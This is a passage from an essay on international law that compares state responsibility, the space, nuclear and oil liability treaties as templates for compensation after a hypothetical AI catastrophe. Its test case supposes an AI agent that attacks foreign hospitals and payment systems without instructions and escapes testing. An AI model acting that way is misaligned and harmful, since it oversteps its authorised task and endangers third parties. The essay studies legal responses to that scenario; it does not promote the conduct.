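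The weakest premise is the general duty. Most lawyers think that state liability without breach exists only where a treaty creates it, and Walton acknowledges that the French jurist Alain Pellet finds no customary basis for it outside environmental law. Several of Walton's examples are *ex gratia* payments, such as American compensation for nuclear tests in the Pacific, which the payer makes without accepting a legal obligation to do so. Custom depends on states acting out of a sense of legal obligation, so such payments are poor evidence of a duty. No government appears to have brought a cyber claim on this basis since 2017.

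### When an AI agent acts without instructions

An AI agent is not a "person or group of persons" under Article 8, so a court would most likely treat it as a tool and ask who deployed it. If a military unit releases an agent that spreads into foreign hospitals, the release is an act of the state, and the claimant does not have to show that any officer chose the hospitals as targets.

Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that a state deploying AI cyber tools is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. Stuxnet, malware reportedly aimed at specific industrial control systems, spread well beyond them, so states have long known that malware can spread past its targets. Marques thinks that a state that skipped testing or supervision could not claim the harm was unforeseeable, and that only very sophisticated or unprecedented tampering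 by an outsider might break the chain of causation. This seems right for tools a government runs itself. But foreseeability bears on whether the state broke a rule and how much it owes, and is not part of the rules on attribution.

A government's influence over a private developer would rarely be enough to make the developer's conduct the state's own. Effective control requires control of the specific operation, and nobody has that if an AI agent begins an attack unprompted. The Commission's commentary also excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control, which is close to what happens when an agent breaks out of a test. The overall control standard would help claimants more because it covers acts that violate instructions. But the ICTY had in mind armed groups whose members obey a commander. To apply the standard here, a court would have to accept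 that a software company is comparable to such a group and that the company's software is part of it.

Another, less famous disagreement could matter more in practice, since governments buy AI services. Suppose a ministry hires a developer to look for weaknesses in the ministry's own network, and the developer's AI agent goes on to attack someone else's. The ICTY thought a state is responsible when a private person breaks international law while carrying out a lawful task for it. Its example was a detective who is hired to protect a foreign diplomat but mistreats the diplomat instead. The Commission's commentary leans the other way. A state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

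Logs could establish technical attribution and show whether a human ordered the attack if they recorded the task the agent received, the account that gave it, each tool the agent used, and whether anyone tried to stop the agent. They would not show what officials told the company in a meeting, so a claimant would need contracts, messages or witnesses to prove that. A log without any harmful instruction helps a government deny that it ordered the attack, but it may also show that nobody was supervising the agent.

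Access to evidence is the other difficulty, since a state that owns the developer may control the most useful logs. In the Srebrenica case, Bosnia asked the ICJ to make Serbia produce unedited minutes of its supreme defence council, but the Court declined.

### Attribution in the test case

If the developer is private and State A gave it no instructions, the attack is not State A's act, even if State A licensed or subsidised the company or bought its products. State A could still make the attack its own by adopting it, for example if it refused to let the developer shut the model down and used the disruption to extract concessions. Otherwise, the injured states can claim only that State A failed to take care. The attack is not State B's act merely because the servers are located there. If the customer was one of State C's own agencies, the decision to deploy the model was State C's decision.

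In the variant, State A owns the developer, but ownership alone does not make the developer's conduct attributable to the state. The Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company was exercising governmental authority or the state was using its ownership to achieve a particular result. A developer selling a model to a foreign customer looks more like the railway selling tickets. Its conduct would be attributable to State A if the developer was legally a government laboratory, or if it was running the model under statutory powers to defend State A's networks. Article 7 would then cover even unauthorised conduct. The claimants could also argue complete dependence if ministers made every significant decision, but Serbia's payments to Bosnian Serb officers were not enough to establish it, which suggests they would need to show much more than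 funding.

Even if the claimants proved attribution, they would still have to show a breach. Two thousand deaths from disabled hospitals would probably violate sovereignty for any state that accepts sovereignty as a rule. State A could adopt the British position, which rejects that rule, and argue that there was no unlawful intervention because an accident coerces nobody. It could add that nobody used force, although Marques notes that several governments judge force mainly by its consequences. Its defence would be stronger for the payment systems, where the damage was mostly financial. Walton's scheme imposes absolute liability for attacks by states, including their unintended effects on third parties, but requires only due diligence for foreseeable and preventable accidents. Under that scheme the claimants would avoid the dispute over which rule was breached, but they might still have to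 argue about care, because State A would say that what its model did was an accident.

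## Space objects: the state pays without fault

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay for the damage when a satellite falls on another country. It must pay whether or not the launch was an official act, the government supervised the operator properly, or the state broke a rule of international law. The convention is the only widely ratified treaty that puts this kind of liability directly on states. By the start of 2025 it had 100 ratifications, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). In more than fifty years, however, it has apparently led to only one formal claim and one payment, of three million Canadian dollars.

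### The rules, in the order of a claim

A claim requires damage, which the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) defines as death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, concludes that the drafters were thinking mainly of physical impact, and possibly of contamination after an impact. Lawyers still disagree about whether the definition covers harm that a satellite causes in other ways, such as through radio signals. *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* points out that it is also unclear whether indirect losses count.

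The claimant must then identify a launching state. A single object can have four: the state that launches it, the state that procures the launch, the state whose territory the rocket leaves from, and the state that owns the launch facility. The definition does not mention private companies. If a company launches from land, the state whose territory it uses is liable anyway. A company's launch from a ship on the high seas is harder to link to a state. Pedrazzi reports that most lawyers rely on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for their companies' space activities and obliges them to authorise and supervise those activities. This responsibility is a large exception to the normal rules of legal attribution.

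Liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. But if one state's satellite damages another's in orbit, the first state pays only if it or its people were at fault. The Convention neither defines fault nor sets a standard for proving it, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* notes.

States that launch an object together are each liable for all the damage it causes, so the injured state can pursue whichever is most likely to pay. The state that pays can then recover from its partners, and the partners may agree on shares in advance. If two satellites collide and the wreckage lands on a third country, each launching state is liable to that country for all the damage. The launching states divide the compensation between them according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

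The launching state's only defence is to prove gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. It loses this defence if its own activity broke international law. The Convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own nationals or to foreigners taking part in the launch.

The claimant has one year from the damage to file a claim. If it could not identify the launching state at first, the year runs from when it did or reasonably should have. It can revise the amount claimed until a year after the full extent of the damage is known.

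Only states can bring claims, and they do so through diplomatic channels. They do not have to go to the launching state's courts first. Victims may sue there instead, but while they do, their government cannot bring a diplomatic claim for the same damage.

If negotiation does not settle the claim within a year, either side can require a claims commission, with one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair. A state cannot block the commission by staying away, because the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair, who can then decide the case alone. The award must restore the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage, and there is no liability cap. But the award is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

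### Why governments agreed

Herbert Reis, the chief American negotiator from 1967, wrote in the Journal of Space Law (1978) that the United States proposed the first draft convention in 1963 because it thought a victim would have no practical chance of proving a foreign launching authority negligent. The United States also wanted full compensation, no duty to exhaust local remedies, and access to an impartial commission.

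The Soviet Union let Hungary submit its side's drafts, which included an exception for natural disasters and would have set compensation under the launching state's own law. Informal talks that India hosted in New Delhi in 1969 helped break the deadlock, and neither proposal was adopted. According to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, the United States also failed to get a cap it wanted on compensation for nuclear damage. Binding arbitration was never likely, since the Soviet bloc distrusted it and, by Reis's account, the United States sought only "impartial advice" from a commission.

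Absolute liability was also easier for governments to accept than it might seem, because in 1972 they ran almost all space programmes and were agreeing to pay for their own accidents. They had dealt with private companies in the 1967 treaty, through a compromise between the United States, which wanted companies to have free access to space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private space activity.

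The space powers also expected to pay little compensation. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, wrote in the same issue of the Journal of Space Law that 6,190 objects had fallen out of orbit by 1978, and that people had found surviving fragments from fewer than 100. Accepting liability earned the space powers goodwill from the countries their satellites flew over, and Reis thought they needed those countries' cooperation.

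### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a naval surveillance satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. At the end of such a satellite's working life, its operators normally pushed the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries, but they lost control of Cosmos 954. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) recounts that the United States saw the satellite sinking, questioned Moscow about it twice, and warned Canada and other allies on 18 January 1978. The governments agreed not to tell the public.

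The satellite broke up over northern Canada on 24 January. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) includes the full statement of claim, in which Canada complains that Moscow had given it no warning. On the day of the breakup, the Soviet ambassador said that surviving parts might have been expected near the Aleutian Islands and that any contamination would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists, but Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers about the reactor.

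Canadian and American teams searched until October, with a break for the spring thaw. The debris had scattered over 124,000 square kilometres, according to a Canadian government account, *COSMOS 954*. Aircraft with radiation sensors flew 608 sorties in the first two months, and the cold kept breaking their equipment. The teams collected about 65 kilograms of material, and all but two of the fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally. The Canadian nuclear regulator estimated that the teams had recovered about 0.1% of the satellite's power source.

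In its first written reply, on 20 February, Moscow regretted that Canada had searched without Soviet specialists. In March it said it had no interest in the debris and Canada could dispose of it as it wished. It did not answer most of the technical questions until its note of 31 May, four months after the crash. In that note it also said that the radiation was generally safe for Canadians, and that it would have called off such a search on its own soil.

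The operation cost Canada C$13,970,143.66, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada left out whatever it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. It also left out interest and American help, worth an estimated three million dollars. Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash.

Canada's main legal difficulty was that the satellite had not hurt anyone or hit anything. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, that this was damage to property under the Convention, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. It also relied on the 1967 treaty and argued that the satellite had violated Canada's sovereignty merely by entering Canadian airspace. Schwartz and Berlin found this last argument "extremely weak".

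Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for all highly dangerous activities. If that were right, states might owe compensation for AI accidents without any new treaty. But the Soviet Union never conceded the point, and no commission ruled on it.

The two governments held three negotiating sessions in 1980 and signed a protocol on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite's disintegration. That was about half of the claim and 21% of what Canada had spent. None of the protocol's three short articles mentions the Convention, liability or damage.

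Canada could have demanded a commission by early 1980. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, Canada had declared that it would accept awards as binding in relation to any state that made the same declaration, but the Soviet Union had not made one. Canada would therefore have waited another year or more for a non-binding recommendation.

The protocol's wording does not support the claim in SSI's study that the Soviet Union, by settling, accepted Canada's claim as valid. I think Pietkiewicz goes too far the other way in concluding that the Convention's provisions are "dead" because diplomats settled the matter without applying them. Diplomacy is the procedure the Convention prescribes, and Canada expressly invoked the Convention.

 

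Once the Soviet Union had admitted that the debris was its own, the main questions left were what counted as damage and how much to pay. In 1992 the UN General Assembly addressed the first question for nuclear-powered satellites by recommending that compensation include search and clean-up costs.

### Later crashes and collisions

In July 1979 the American space station Skylab scattered tons of debris over the Australian desert. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, had promised that the United States would pay anyone who could prove damage. Nobody reported any, and Australia made no claim.

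The best chance to test the fault rule came on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The collision produced around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, but neither government made a claim. To recover anything, the United States would have had to prove Russian fault. Russia could have answered that a dead satellite cannot steer, that no binding rule required it to remove the satellite from orbit, and that Iridium could have moved its own. Russia was also arguably a launching state of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Kazakhstan.

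About a tonne of debris now falls to Earth every week (The Irish Times, *Watch the skies*, 2026). In 2024 a piece of a battery pallet from the International Space Station went through the roof and two floors of a family's house in Florida (Brown, *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*, 2026). The Convention does not let Americans claim against the United States, so the family asked NASA for about $80,000 under American law.

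In December 2024, a metal ring weighing about 500 kilograms fell on Mukuku, a village in Kenya. The Kenya Space Agency identified it as part of a rocket. Nation.Africa's *Rocket debris* reported that Kenya had notified India of a compensation demand, but the agency soon issued a "rebuttal of disinformation". No formal claim has become public.

### Which state "launches" a model

An AI treaty on the same pattern would need an equivalent of the launching state. There are at least four candidates.

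| Liable state | In the test case | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer trained the model | Probably State A | Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide | Developers could train in a state outside the treaty |
| Where the model runs | State B | This state can order a shutdown | It may know nothing about the model, and copies can move |
| Where the developer released or sold the model | Probably State A | Release is a deliberate decision by an identifiable company | A theft or an escape from testing may not count as a release |
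| Which state licensed the model | State A, if it has a licensing system | A public register would prove it | A state could avoid liability by licensing nothing |

The space treaty avoids a similar choice by making every candidate state liable. An AI treaty that did the same would be generous to victims, but a small country that rents out data centres might then owe the full cost of a catastrophe caused by a system it had no part in designing. Such a country would probably not join. A more realistic treaty might make the developer's home state liable, and add the host state only once it has been warned and has had time to act.

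Tracing the model is a bigger problem. Cosmos 954 could be traced because the Soviet Union had told the UN about the launch, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet scientist admitted its origin at the UN three weeks after the crash. A model is harder to trace because it can be copied exactly, altered and run in another country under another name. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and absolute liability would not have helped it find out.

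Even if the system is traced successfully, it might still be unclear who should pay. On the usual reading of the Convention, a launching state keeps that status permanently, even if the satellite changes owners. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a stranger in another country retrains a copy to attack hospitals. Under the space rule, the developer's home state would have to pay for damage caused by that copy and every other one, indefinitely. This would give governments a strong reason to ban the publication of weights. Some people would welcome such a ban, but a compensation treaty would be an odd way to bring it about.

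### Whether states should pay for AI without breach

Reis's argument about evidence applies to AI at least as well as it did to satellites. A hospital in one country can hardly find out which tests a developer in another country skipped. Liability without breach removes the need to prove which tests were skipped, or that better supervision would have prevented the harm.

Making the state liable also puts the debt on a party that might be able to pay. A company that owes $300 billion will usually go bankrupt, whereas a large state can borrow. The state can license, inspect and stop a developer before an accident, and it has more reason to do so if it will have to pay. The rule is arguably fairer too. Pedrazzi sees the space regime as a way of sharing the cost of activities that benefit humanity but are dangerous. A country that is home to a frontier developer gets tax revenue and strategic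 advantage, while foreigners carry part of the risk. A government can also pay without admitting wrongdoing, which may have made the Soviet payment easier.

If the state pays, taxpayers would be insuring private companies, which might then take less care. Governments can reduce this problem by recovering the money from the company. *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet backed a bill in November 2026 that would let the state recover an entire treaty payment from a satellite operator, even one that was not at fault. Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident. The United States instead leaves more of the cost of large accidents with the government. It requires launch companies to insure against claims by outsiders, up to $500 million, and the government may cover the next few billion dollars if Congress votes the money. Recovery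 works for accidents the company can survive, but neither approach would come close to covering $300 billion.

The Convention sets no minimum for claims, and it hardly needs one, because satellites rarely hit anything. But people use AI systems for fraud and hacking every day. Under a similar treaty for AI, governments could file claims against each other constantly unless it set a threshold, such as a number of deaths or serious physical damage.

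If a state is liable only when a model is traced to it, it also has a reason to conceal where the model came from. The Convention does little to prevent this. It gives no one the power to demand documents, and after a large-scale disaster the launching state need only "examine the possibility" of providing rapid assistance. Canada waited four months for details of the reactor, which would be far too long if the disaster involved a model that was still running.

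The space regime is only weak evidence that states would accept uncapped liability for private AI firms. States already bear uncapped liability for launches by private companies, which now carry out many of them, and no major space power has left the Convention. But the most that any state has paid is C$3 million, and governments would expect AI claims to be larger and more frequent. The United States and China would take on most of the liability, although each would also gain protection against the other's models. They would probably insist on a cap, as the United States tried to do for nuclear damage from satellites. The case for liability without breach is strongest for deaths and physical damage from models that the developer still controls, and weakest for altered copies of published models.

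### The space rules applied to the test case

If the Convention covered AI models and every state involved had joined, the 2,000 deaths and the ruined hospital equipment would clearly count as damage. Most of the $300 billion might not. A shop that lost a week's sales because payments stopped has suffered no injury or property damage, and the Convention requires full compensation only for the damage it covers.

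State A would be liable for all the damage because the developer is based there, and so would State B because the model ran from its territory. Whether State A owned the developer would make almost no difference. State C's position is less clear, because its customer bought the service but the state itself procured nothing.

State A could not defend itself by showing that the model had passed every test or that a thief had released it. It could ask for a reduction if a hospital had been grossly negligent, for example by ignoring urgent security warnings for years, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

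The 40 injured states would have a year from identifying the source to make their claims. They could join in a single proceeding and jointly appoint one commissioner. They would have an award about two and a half years after claiming, allowing a year for negotiation, up to six months to form the commission and a year for its decision. The award would bind State A only if it had agreed to that in advance. Otherwise, the award would be a recommendation that State A had to consider in good faith. On the claimants' figures, the recommended payment would be more than 100,000 times what the Soviet Union paid Canada. State A could offer a fraction of that, and the Convention gives the injured states no way to force it to pay the rest.

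## Nuclear accidents: one operator pays, up to a limit

The nuclear liability treaties are civil liability conventions, so if a reactor accident in one member country harms people in another, the victims sue the company that ran the reactor. The state pays only when the company's insurance is not enough. Most countries limit what the company owes.

These treaties have never applied to a major accident. The Soviet Union did not belong to any of them at the time of Chernobyl in 1986, and neither did Japan at the time of Fukushima in 2011. But Japan had a national law based on similar principles, so Fukushima is the best available evidence of how much compensation such a system can pay.

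### What the operator owes

Western European governments adopted the Paris Convention in 1960. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, administers it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. Governments have since revised both conventions, and the current rules are similar on most points. They are set out in OECD NEA's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005) and IAEA's *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1998).

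The operator is whoever the national authority designates or recognises as the operator, usually the licence holder. A victim has to prove that a nuclear incident caused the damage, and the operator is then liable even if it was not at fault. Only war, civil war and insurrection excuse the operator, although a court may reduce the payment to a victim who was grossly negligent or caused the damage on purpose. The operator would therefore have to pay for damage from ordinary criminal sabotage.

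Because of channelling, victims cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor or the firm that supplied a faulty valve. The operator can recover money only from a firm whose contract provides for it or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and insurers can put all their cover for a plant into one policy instead of spreading it over dozens of suppliers. The drawback is that a careless supplier may pay nothing.

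Channelling also prevents victims from claiming for some losses. The 1997 version of the Vienna Convention lets national law determine whether certain losses, such as lost income, are compensated. If the law of the competent court excludes one of these losses, the victim cannot claim it from the operator or anyone else.

Each country sets its own liability cap, but the treaties set a minimum. Under the revised Paris Convention, the minimum is €700 million per accident, or €70 million for low-risk installations. Under the 1997 Vienna text, it is 300 million SDR, a little over $400 million, and the state may provide up to half of that from public funds. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security for its liability. If the security is missing or too small, the state where the plant stands must cover the shortfall, up to the required amount. An insurer that wants to cancel must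 give the authorities two months' notice.

Victims have 30 years from the accident to sue over deaths and injuries, and 10 years for other damage. National law may also require them to sue within three years of learning about the damage and who is liable for it.

### One court for victims in every country

Only the courts of the member state where the accident happened can hear claims, and that state must choose a single court to hear them all. If nobody can establish where the accident happened, the case goes to the state where the liable operator's installation is. Claims from every affected country therefore go to the same court, which can divide a limited sum among all the claimants.

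The court must treat foreign victims the same as local ones. Any state may sue on behalf of its nationals and residents if they agree, which could spare thousands of families from hiring lawyers abroad. Once the judgment is final, the other member states must enforce it without reopening the merits, although the Vienna text makes exceptions for fraud, an unfair hearing and conflict with public policy. A state that runs a reactor cannot claim sovereign immunity in the court with jurisdiction, except when a winning claimant tries to seize its property.

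The treaties also protect some victims in countries that have not joined. The revised Paris Convention covers damage in any state that has no nuclear installations. The 1997 Vienna text covers damage wherever it occurs, but lets members exclude non-members that have nuclear installations and do not offer equivalent benefits in return. An AI treaty could easily adopt a similar rule, which would protect the many countries with no frontier AI developer and give countries that have one a reason to join.

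Neither convention affects states' rights under general international law, so an injured state could still bring a due diligence claim of its own.

### How the treaties fit together

| Treaty | Members | Minimum sum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1960, as revised | 16, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom | €700 million |
| Brussels supplement to Paris, 1963, as revised | 13 of the Paris members | €1.5 billion in total |
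| Vienna, 1963 | 48, including Russia | $5 million at the 1963 gold value of the dollar |
| Vienna, as revised in 1997 | A smaller group, including Argentina, Romania and the United Arab Emirates | 300 million SDR |
| Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | 12, including the United States, Japan, India, Canada and the United Kingdom | 300 million SDR, plus a shared fund |

The count for the 1963 Vienna Convention comes from Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). The convention's $5 million minimum is more reasonable than it appears, because that sum bought about 143,000 ounces of gold in 1963. At $4,000 an ounce, the same gold would be worth about $570 million, more than the minimum in the 1997 text.

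At first, Paris Convention members had no special obligations to victims in Vienna Convention countries, and vice versa. The Joint Protocol of 1988, which governments adopted after Chernobyl, links the two groups. Victims in a state that has joined the protocol can rely on the other group's convention if the state where the plant stands has also joined the protocol. The United Kingdom signed the protocol in 1988, but IAEA records from February 2026 show no ratification.

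The Convention on Supplementary Compensation was meant to include states outside the Paris and Vienna conventions. A state can join if it belongs to either of those conventions or if its national law follows the same principles. Negotiators added an exception, with the United States in mind, for states whose older law lets victims sue suppliers but ensures that someone else pays. The exception shows that a treaty can protect suppliers financially without barring claims against them.

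When an accident costs more than the national 300 million SDR, all members pay into a shared fund. IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) sets contributions at 300 SDR for each megawatt of a member's thermal reactor power, plus 10% of the total, which members split in proportion to their UN dues. The convention could enter into force only when its members had 400,000 megawatts between them, at which point the fund would hold at most 132 million SDR. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country of the accident.

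In January 2026 the members agreed to stop charging states that have no reactors. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) calculates that this will cost the fund 3,756 SDR, or about £4,000. The department thinks the charge, though small, may have discouraged countries from joining. All 12 members must ratify the amendment before it takes effect.

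The network still has large gaps. China, South Korea and South Africa have national laws similar to the conventions but have not joined any of them, according to *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from WNTI, a trade body for nuclear transport. The United States, France and Russia all have large reactor fleets but have no liability treaty in common. Where two countries have no treaty link, victims have only the ordinary rules on jurisdiction and applicable law, according to WNTI. They might then sue suppliers as well, and the department wants more countries to join partly to avoid such claims.

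### The Brussels tiers, and what they would leave unpaid

The Brussels convention provides more money than the other treaties. The revised version took effect on 1 January 2022, almost 18 years after governments adopted it. Its members now include France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

Suppose an accident at a French reactor causes €2 billion of damage, and France has set the operator's liability at the minimum. The operator's insurance pays the first €700 million. France pays the next €500 million from public funds. All 13 members, including France, then contribute €300 million between them, 35% of it in proportion to their economies and 65% in proportion to their reactor power. That brings the total to €1.5 billion, and the last €500 million goes unpaid unless France provides more.

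France has well over half of the group's reactor capacity, so it would pay much of the shared tier. A pool does little to spread a risk if one member creates most of it. An AI pool would have the same problem, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

In the test case, €1.5 billion would cover about 0.6% of the $300 billion in losses. If the 40 injured states divided the money equally, each would receive €37.5 million, compared with an average loss of $7.5 billion.

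The victims' families would get more if their claims were paid first. The 1997 Vienna text requires courts to give priority to claims for death and injury when the damage exceeds the cap. If the 2,000 bereaved families were the only claimants with priority, €1.5 billion would give them €750,000 each. The Vienna minimum would give them 150,000 SDR each, or over $200,000, roughly nine times the most that the International Court of Justice's award to Congo could have provided per death. Claims from injured survivors would reduce these amounts, and hospitals, shops and banks would probably get nothing.

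Many of the business losses might not qualify anyway. The Paris Convention covers economic loss that follows from injury or property damage, but only as far as the competent court's law allows. The 1997 Vienna text adds other economic loss, again only if national law permits it. Businesses that lost sales in the payment failure would therefore depend on the law of a country they may never have dealt with.

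### What Fukushima cost, and who paid

Japan's compensation act of 1961 made the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable regardless of fault and without limit, and channelled all claims to it. The act excused the operator if the cause was an exceptionally grave natural disaster. The earthquake behind the tsunami was the strongest ever recorded in Japan, but the government judged that the exception did not apply, and TEPCO paid. The Paris and Vienna revisions have since dropped this defence. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation keeps it for states that belong to neither of the older treaties, unless their own law removes it.

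TEPCO had to hold ¥120 billion of financial security for the plant. By 2023 it had paid out more than ¥10 trillion, or about $70 billion at that year's exchange rate, some of it for decontamination. The security covered about 1% of that, and the full Brussels amount would have covered about 2%.

Most of the rest came through a public body created in 2011. The government funds this body with bonds, the body passes the money to TEPCO, and TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities repay it over several decades. The utilities recover much of their share from electricity customers, while the government pays the interest. In 2012 the government also took control of TEPCO by investing ¥1 trillion. So although the law placed unlimited liability on one company, taxpayers and households across Japan have paid a good part of the cost.

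Strict liability did make a difference, however, because evacuees could claim against TEPCO without showing that better precautions would have prevented the accident. They also sued the Japanese state for regulating TEPCO badly, and Japan's Supreme Court rejected that claim in June 2022. The court reasoned that a sea wall ordered by regulators would probably not have prevented the accident, because the tsunami was much larger than experts had predicted. The claim against Serbia over Srebrenica produced no compensation for much the same reason.

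Few foreigners had claims, because most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific. The best-known exception is a group of American sailors who took part in the relief effort and said radiation had made them ill. They sued in California, against both TEPCO and General Electric, which had designed the reactors. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims. It applied Japan's channelling rule to General Electric and left the claim against TEPCO to the Japanese courts.

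Fukushima suggests that this kind of system can pay tens of billions of dollars, but only if a government keeps the liable company in business. Japan's government could do that for TEPCO partly because millions of households needed its electricity. An AI developer's customers could switch to a competitor, and its home government would have less reason to rescue it for the sake of victims who mostly lived abroad.

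### Which company would be the AI operator

A nuclear licence identifies the operator before anything goes wrong. An AI treaty could do the same by requiring each member state to license its frontier developers and designate each one as the operator of its own models. The developer is probably the best choice for the test case, because it decided how to train and test the model and is easier to insure than thousands of customers.

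The server company in State B and the customer in State C would then not be liable to the victims. This is harder to defend than protecting a valve maker, because a customer might connect the model to hospital networks against the developer's advice, or a server company might ignore requests to shut it down. Contracts could let the developer recover some of its costs from them. A treaty could also limit channelling's protection to companies that had no control over the model, or follow the American exception and let victims sue everyone, with one insurance policy covering all the defendants.

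The rules for moving nuclear material could be adapted to AI models that change hands. Liability can pass to the recipient, who must normally be the operator of another nuclear installation, by written contract or when the recipient takes charge of the material. Under the Paris rules, a contract transfers liability only if the recipient has a direct economic interest in the material. Similar rules for AI could let a developer transfer liability to another licensed and insured AI company, but not to a small customer that could never pay the damages.

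If nuclear material causes damage while outside any installation, the last operator that held it is generally liable under the Paris rules. The same rule would make a developer pay for harm caused by stolen model weights, which would at least encourage it to guard them. For weights published for anyone to download, the rule would work much like the space treaty's permanent liability, except that the developer would pay instead of the state.

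### Which court would hear the claims

Unlike a reactor accident, an AI catastrophe may have no obvious location. In the test case, applying the nuclear rule literally would probably send claims to the courts of State B, where the servers are. Those courts might have little connection with the developer and little experience with claims of this size.

State A's courts would be a more practical choice. The developer's records, staff and assets are mostly there, so victims could collect without having to enforce the judgment in another country. But State A's judges would apply State A's law to victims from all 40 countries, including its rules on how much to award for a death and whether to compensate lost sales. The ban on discrimination would not help much, since a rule that sets compensation too low for everyone treats foreigners and locals equally. State A would also have a financial interest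 in low awards if it had to pay whatever the insurance did not cover.

Under the Paris Convention, if courts in more than one member state could have jurisdiction, an international tribunal can choose the state most closely connected with the accident and most affected by it. The Vienna Convention leaves this choice to the states concerned, which may not agree. An AI treaty could go further by setting its own minimum compensation rules, so that compensation would depend less on which country's courts heard the case.

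### Whether a cap could be justified

According to the preamble of the Paris Convention, governments wanted to ensure adequate compensation for victims without holding back nuclear power. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not offer unlimited cover. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry account, describes the state as the "insurer of last resort" above the limit.

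The first part of that argument is weak for AI. Companies already build frontier models without a cap, so they evidently don't need one to enter the business. A cap would also subsidize developers, who would keep the profits from riskier models while victims or taxpayers bore the largest losses. The insurance argument is stronger, because insurers have little data on AI catastrophes and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

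But a government can limit the compulsory insurance without limiting the liability. Germany, Japan and Switzerland do this for nuclear operators, as WNTI notes, and the Paris Convention expressly allows it. Victims then have a guaranteed minimum and can pursue the company's other assets for the rest. If an AI developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, those assets could pay victims far more than the insurance would, unless the catastrophe destroyed the company's value first.

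The guaranteed part could also be larger than €1.5 billion. In the United States, all operators of large reactors must contribute after a major accident at any of their plants, which raises the money available to roughly $16 billion. That would cover only about 5% of the losses in the test case, but it is many times the amount needed to compensate for the deaths.

The United States and China may refuse to join a treaty without a cap. In that case, the cap should at least depend on the developer's behaviour. The nuclear treaties keep the cap even when an operator was reckless, although the Convention on Supplementary Compensation lets the state where the plant stands recover public money from an operator at fault. An AI treaty could remove the cap for a developer that skipped required tests or hid a known danger. Victims would then have to prove fault only for compensation above the cap.

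## Oil spills: an industry fund pays what the shipowner does not

Like the nuclear treaties, the oil treaties make one operator, the shipowner, liable without fault up to a cap. Above the cap, companies that receive oil by sea pay, even if they had nothing to do with the ship. The treaties cover spills of persistent oil, such as crude and heavy fuel oil, from tankers. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the London organisation that collects and distributes the industry's money, have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978 and paid £823 million, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

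### From the Torrey Canyon to a shared bill

In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall and polluted the English and French coasts. Its owner was a Bermudan company with few assets within reach of either government. Britain managed to serve its writ only when a sister ship called at Singapore. The owner tried in the American courts to limit its liability to the value of what was left of the ship, a single lifeboat worth $50, before settling with Britain and France for £3 million in 1969.

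Governments then disagreed about whether the shipowner or the oil industry should pay for such spills, and eventually split the cost. A 1969 convention made the shipowner liable, and a 1971 convention set up a fund because the cost "should in part be borne by the oil cargo interests". The versions now in force date from 1992. Governments added an optional third layer in 2003, after two large spills showed that the fund was too small.

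### Three layers of money

| Layer | Who pays | Most available for one spill, counting the layers before it | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | The shipowner, through insurance | 4.51 million to 89.77 million SDR, depending on the ship's size | At least 123 |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year | 203 million SDR, a little under $300 million | 123 |
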